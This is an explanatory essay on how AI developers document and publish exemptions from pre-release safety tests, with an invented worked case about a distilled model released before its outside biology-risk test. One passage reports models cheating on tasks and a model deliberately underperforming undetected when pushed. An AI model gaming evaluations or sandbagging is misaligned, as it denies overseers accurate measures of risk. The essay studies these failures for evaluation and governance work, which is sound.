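| Decision | The approver's position and a summary of any dissent | The signed approval and the full objections |
| End | The date and the events that would end the exemption sooner | The plan for completing the missing work |

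The developer should publish the summary before the model's release whenever possible, and update it when the exemption ends or is renewed. If the summary would reveal a weakness that attackers could use, the developer can at first publish only the kind of harm involved, the approver's job title and the exemption's end date, then add the rest once the weakness is gone.

A developer should also publish the number of exemptions in force, including those it cannot yet describe. If it reports nine and describes six, journalists and regulators know to ask about the other three.

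## A worked exemption for an invented model

The developer, its two models and all the test results in the request below are invented. The developer sells a large model called Heron and wants to release Wren, a smaller and cheaper model distilled from Heron's answers. In January, an outside laboratory tested whether Heron could help with biological weapons. The developer's framework requires the same test for every new model, but the laboratory cannot test Wren until August.

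The required test lasts 20 business days, which the EU Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls appropriate for most risks and test methods. Real tests can be shorter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.

### The request

Most of the fields follow the list in NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), which also includes whether and when the project will comply.

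| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Release Wren 1.0 on May 18 with Heron's biology protections and no fine-tuning, and complete the outside test by September. |
| Requirement | Framework version 2.3, rule B4: "An independent team with expertise in biology must test each new model for at least 20 business days before release." |
| Purpose | People who gain nothing from the release look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that the builders missed. |
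| Owner | The head of biosecurity, who reports to the board and has no release targets |
| Reason | The laboratory can start on August 3. We want to release Wren in May because it costs customers a fifth as much as Heron. We have no safety reason for the earlier date. |
| Scope | Wren 1.0, build 4417, on our own servers. Customers cannot fine-tune it, download its weights or connect it to laboratory software. |
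| Evidence on ability | We trained copies of both models not to refuse. Each answered the same 600 unpublished biology questions ten times, at the highest reasoning setting. Heron scored 58% and Wren 51%. The upper bound on Wren's lead is −4.2 points. |
| Evidence on safeguards | With its filter on, Wren blocked 291 of 300 dangerous requests. Heron blocked 293. |
| Results that would have led to refusal | An upper bound above zero, or fewer than 285 blocked requests. We set both limits on April 20, before testing. |
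| Compensating measures and their test | Wren gets all of Heron's biology protections, whatever its own score. Two biologists from the outside laboratory spent three days trying to get past them and failed at all 20 tasks they had planned. |
| Dissent | Our virologist objected that Wren beat Heron by two questions on the 60 about hands-on laboratory problems: "This is what attackers find hardest, and we don't know which model is better at it." Reply: We agree. The August test will start there. |
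| Approval | The head of biosecurity agreed on May 12. Because of the dissent, the decision to accept the risk went to the board's safety committee, which signed on May 13. |
| End date | September 11. The laboratory will report by September 9. Any request for renewal is due by August 14. |
| Events that end it sooner | Any customer can fine-tune Wren. Wren gains a new tool. Somebody gets usable weapons help from it. We or the laboratory find a fault in Heron's January test. We start training a successor on Wren's answers. |
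| When it ends | Heron answers all biology questions that customers send to Wren. |
| Register entry | No. 31. Route to harm: biological weapons. Relies on: Heron's January test, Heron's filter, the weekend security team. Other exemptions on this route: none. |

The developer publishes this summary on May 15, three days before the release:

> We will release Wren 1.0 before completing the 20-day outside biology test that rule B4 of our framework requires. The test starts on August 3. Until it is complete, Wren will have the same biology protections as Heron, and customers cannot fine-tune it. Wren scored lower than Heron on 600 biology questions, but one reviewer objected that Wren may be better at hands-on laboratory problems. Our board's safety committee accepted the risk. The exemption ends on September 11, or sooner if customers can fine-tune Wren or we find a fault in Heron's test.

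### Why the request is so specific

The scope includes a build number because the same model name may refer to more than one version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions.

The developer compared copies that do not refuse, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of one test about dangerous pathogens. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version meant for release refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A version without refusals usually found a known but impractical way to evade them.

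The evidence also includes the number of questions and runs, which developers do not report consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three model reports that used versions of the same virology test gave different details about it.

The virologist's objection matters, even though it concerns only two questions, because small models can do surprisingly well. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller members of a family. On a 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, the smaller Terra scored higher than the flagship Sol when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Terra's higher score may have been due to chance, as may Wren's result. But if answers to these 60 questions vary as much as those to the full set, Wren could be up to 12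 points better than Heron at this kind of problem.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher's main score without keeping the teacher's other qualities, so the developer tested Wren's safeguards separately. The questions also had to be unpublished because, according to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher that has trained on a benchmark can pass some of that knowledge to a student that never saw the questions. If only part of the knowledge transfers, it inflates the teacher's score more than the student's, and the student looks weaker by comparison than it is.

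The committee's decision is defensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Twenty failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and three days is a short time for two people to look for new tricks. The decision is defensible mainly because Wren stays on the developer's servers with Heron's protections, so the developer can still withdraw it. The same evidence would not justify publishing Wren's weights.

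### Customers get fine-tuning access

On July 20, two months after the release, a product team lets 12 customers fine-tune Wren. The exemption ends that day. The listed end event covers fine-tuning by "any customer", so nobody has to argue about whether 12 is a significant number. The system that grants fine-tuning access should have checked the register and blocked the request, but the team used an older system without that check. A weekly comparison of the register with the product's settings reveals the change on July 23.

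The developer then has to do the following:

1. Turn off fine-tuning and suspend the copies that customers have already made.
2. Send biology questions to Heron, as the exemption specifies.
3. Search three days of logs from the 12 customers for dangerous use.
4. Report the lapse to the safety committee and update the public summary.

Sending questions to Heron would not be enough by itself. A customer could train a copy of Wren to take and answer questions in a code that the filter does not recognize, so the system could not identify which questions to redirect.

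Once fine-tuning is off, the evidence about build 4417 is relevant again, and the committee could reinstate the exemption for that version. Allowing fine-tuning would require a new request with new tests, including the tests against fine-tuning attacks that the EU Code calls for. The laboratory is due to start two weeks later, so it would be easier to leave fine-tuning off and add it to the August test.

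### Heron's test turns out to be weak

Suppose instead that on June 22 the outside laboratory publishes a correction explaining that a software fault in January cut off Heron's longer answers, so the test understated what the model could do. Such corrections depend on evaluators being willing to admit mistakes. SecureBio, for example, promises to publish errata when it finds errors in its reports.

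Real measurements can be very inaccurate. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours, counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. A model may also do badly on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to.

The correction ends Wren's exemption immediately, because a fault in Heron's test is one of the listed events that end it. With only an end date, the exemption would have continued for another 81 days. Wren may still know less than Heron, as the 600-question comparison found, but that does little to show Wren is safe when nobody knows how dangerous Heron is. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also warns that a small, undiscovered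 weakness in a teacher can become a larger one in its student.

This event exposes a mistake in the exemption. When the exemption ends, biology questions go to Heron, the model now in doubt. The register entry shows that the exemption relies on Heron's January test, but nobody noticed that the fallback relies on it too. The committee could have found the problem in May by asking what the developer would do if the test was wrong.

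The developer now has to block advanced biology questions on both models and have Heron tested again. It must also search the register for every other exemption that relies on the January test. If the new test shows that Heron needs stronger protections, Wren should get them too. The developer can ask for a new exemption for Wren only after that, and by then the August test may have made one unnecessary.

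None of this helps if nobody discovers the fault. That is a good reason to postpone the outside test of Wren rather than cancel it, since a second team looking at a closely related model might notice what the first team missed.

### A bad version of the same request

The developer could have sent the committee this instead:

> Wren has a similar architecture to Heron, which passed an external evaluation. It is smaller, so it is less capable. There have been no incidents in internal use. Wren will launch with robust safeguards. We therefore consider the risk low and will continue to monitor it.

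| Sentence | What a reviewer cannot check |
|---|---|
| "Wren has a similar architecture to Heron, which passed an external evaluation." | Which version of Heron passed, when, and what counted as passing. Architecture also says little about what a model learned in training. |
| "As a smaller model, it is less capable." | At what, by how much and on how many questions. |
| "There have been no incidents in internal use." | How many people used Wren, whether any of them asked about dangerous biology, and who would have noticed. |
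| "Wren will launch with robust safeguards." | Which safeguards, who tested them and how often they failed. |
| "We therefore consider the risk low and will continue to monitor it." | Who considers it low, what result would change their minds, and what they would do then. |

The request would not help in either of the events above, although every sentence in it could be true of Wren and a busy approver might well sign it. It doesn't exclude fine-tuning, so the product team could turn fine-tuning on without breaking any condition. Its claim that Heron "passed an external evaluation" would still be true after the laboratory's correction.

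Real claims can fall between the two versions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI concluded from a demanding test that Sol was below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It extended this finding to Terra and Luna in one sentence, because they are smaller and did worse on tests such as its internal hacking puzzles. This is much better than the bad version because OpenAI named its evidence and gave the scores in the same document. The inference is also reasonable. But Sol had solved nearly all the puzzles, so the puzzles could not measure how far ahead it was on harder work. And if OpenAI had later withdrawn its finding about Sol, it would have needed a new argument for the other two.

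### What the good version costs

Outside evaluators publish little about staffing. SecureBio reported that three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning GPT-5.5 by hand, but that figure excludes the automated tests and the writing. The hours below are therefore assumptions, based on eight-hour days, and could easily be wrong by half.

| Work on the exemption | Who and how long | Hours |
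|---|---|---|
| Make a copy of Wren that does not refuse | One engineer, three days | 24 |
| Compare the models on 600 questions | Two engineers, four days | 64 |
| Test the safeguards on 300 requests | Two people, three days | 48 |
| Try to get past the protections | Two outside biologists, three days | 48 |
| Support the outside biologists | One engineer, two days | 16 |
| Write the request and answer objections | Two people, two days | 32 |
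| Review and approve it | Five people, four hours each | 20 |
| Prepare the register entry and public summary | One person, a day and a half | 12 |
| Check the conditions until September 11 | Two hours a week for 17 weeks | 34 |
| **Total** | | **298** |

Suppose the full test takes three outside experts 20 full-time days, or 480 hours. The developer adds 80 hours of an engineer's time, 24 hours for the copy that does not refuse, and 20 hours to review the results. The total is 604 hours, about twice as many as the exemption takes.

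But Wren's exemption only postpones the full test, so the developer has to do the work for both. It can reuse the copy, which brings the total to 878 hours. The exemption adds 274 hours of work, or about 34 working days, and lets the developer release Wren almost 17 weeks earlier. That is little work for four months of sales, so a developer can't credibly say that a proper request is too much work, although the bad version is tempting because it takes about ten minutes.

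If the exemption permanently replaced the full test, it would save staff time only when the test was long. Under these assumptions, a test of nine business days takes about as many hours as the exemption, and one as short as SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 would take about 210 hours. The comparison also depends on who pays the outsiders. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other projects. If the laboratory paid its own staff, the developer would spend 250 hours on the exemption and only 124 on the full 20-day test.

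After each of the two events above, a new request would need another copy, comparison, safeguard test and review, which would take another 156 hours. If both events happened, the exemption would take 610 hours in total, slightly more than the test it was meant to avoid.

A developer should therefore run the evaluation if the laboratory can start within a few weeks, or if the developer already plans to offer fine-tuning or new tools. Some developers test smaller models anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests in several risk areas, although Anthropic judged that the model did not advance its capability frontier. For Wren, the easiest option would have been to give the laboratory an early copy in January, while its experts were already testing Heron. Much of the August work would then have been done before anyone needed an exemption.
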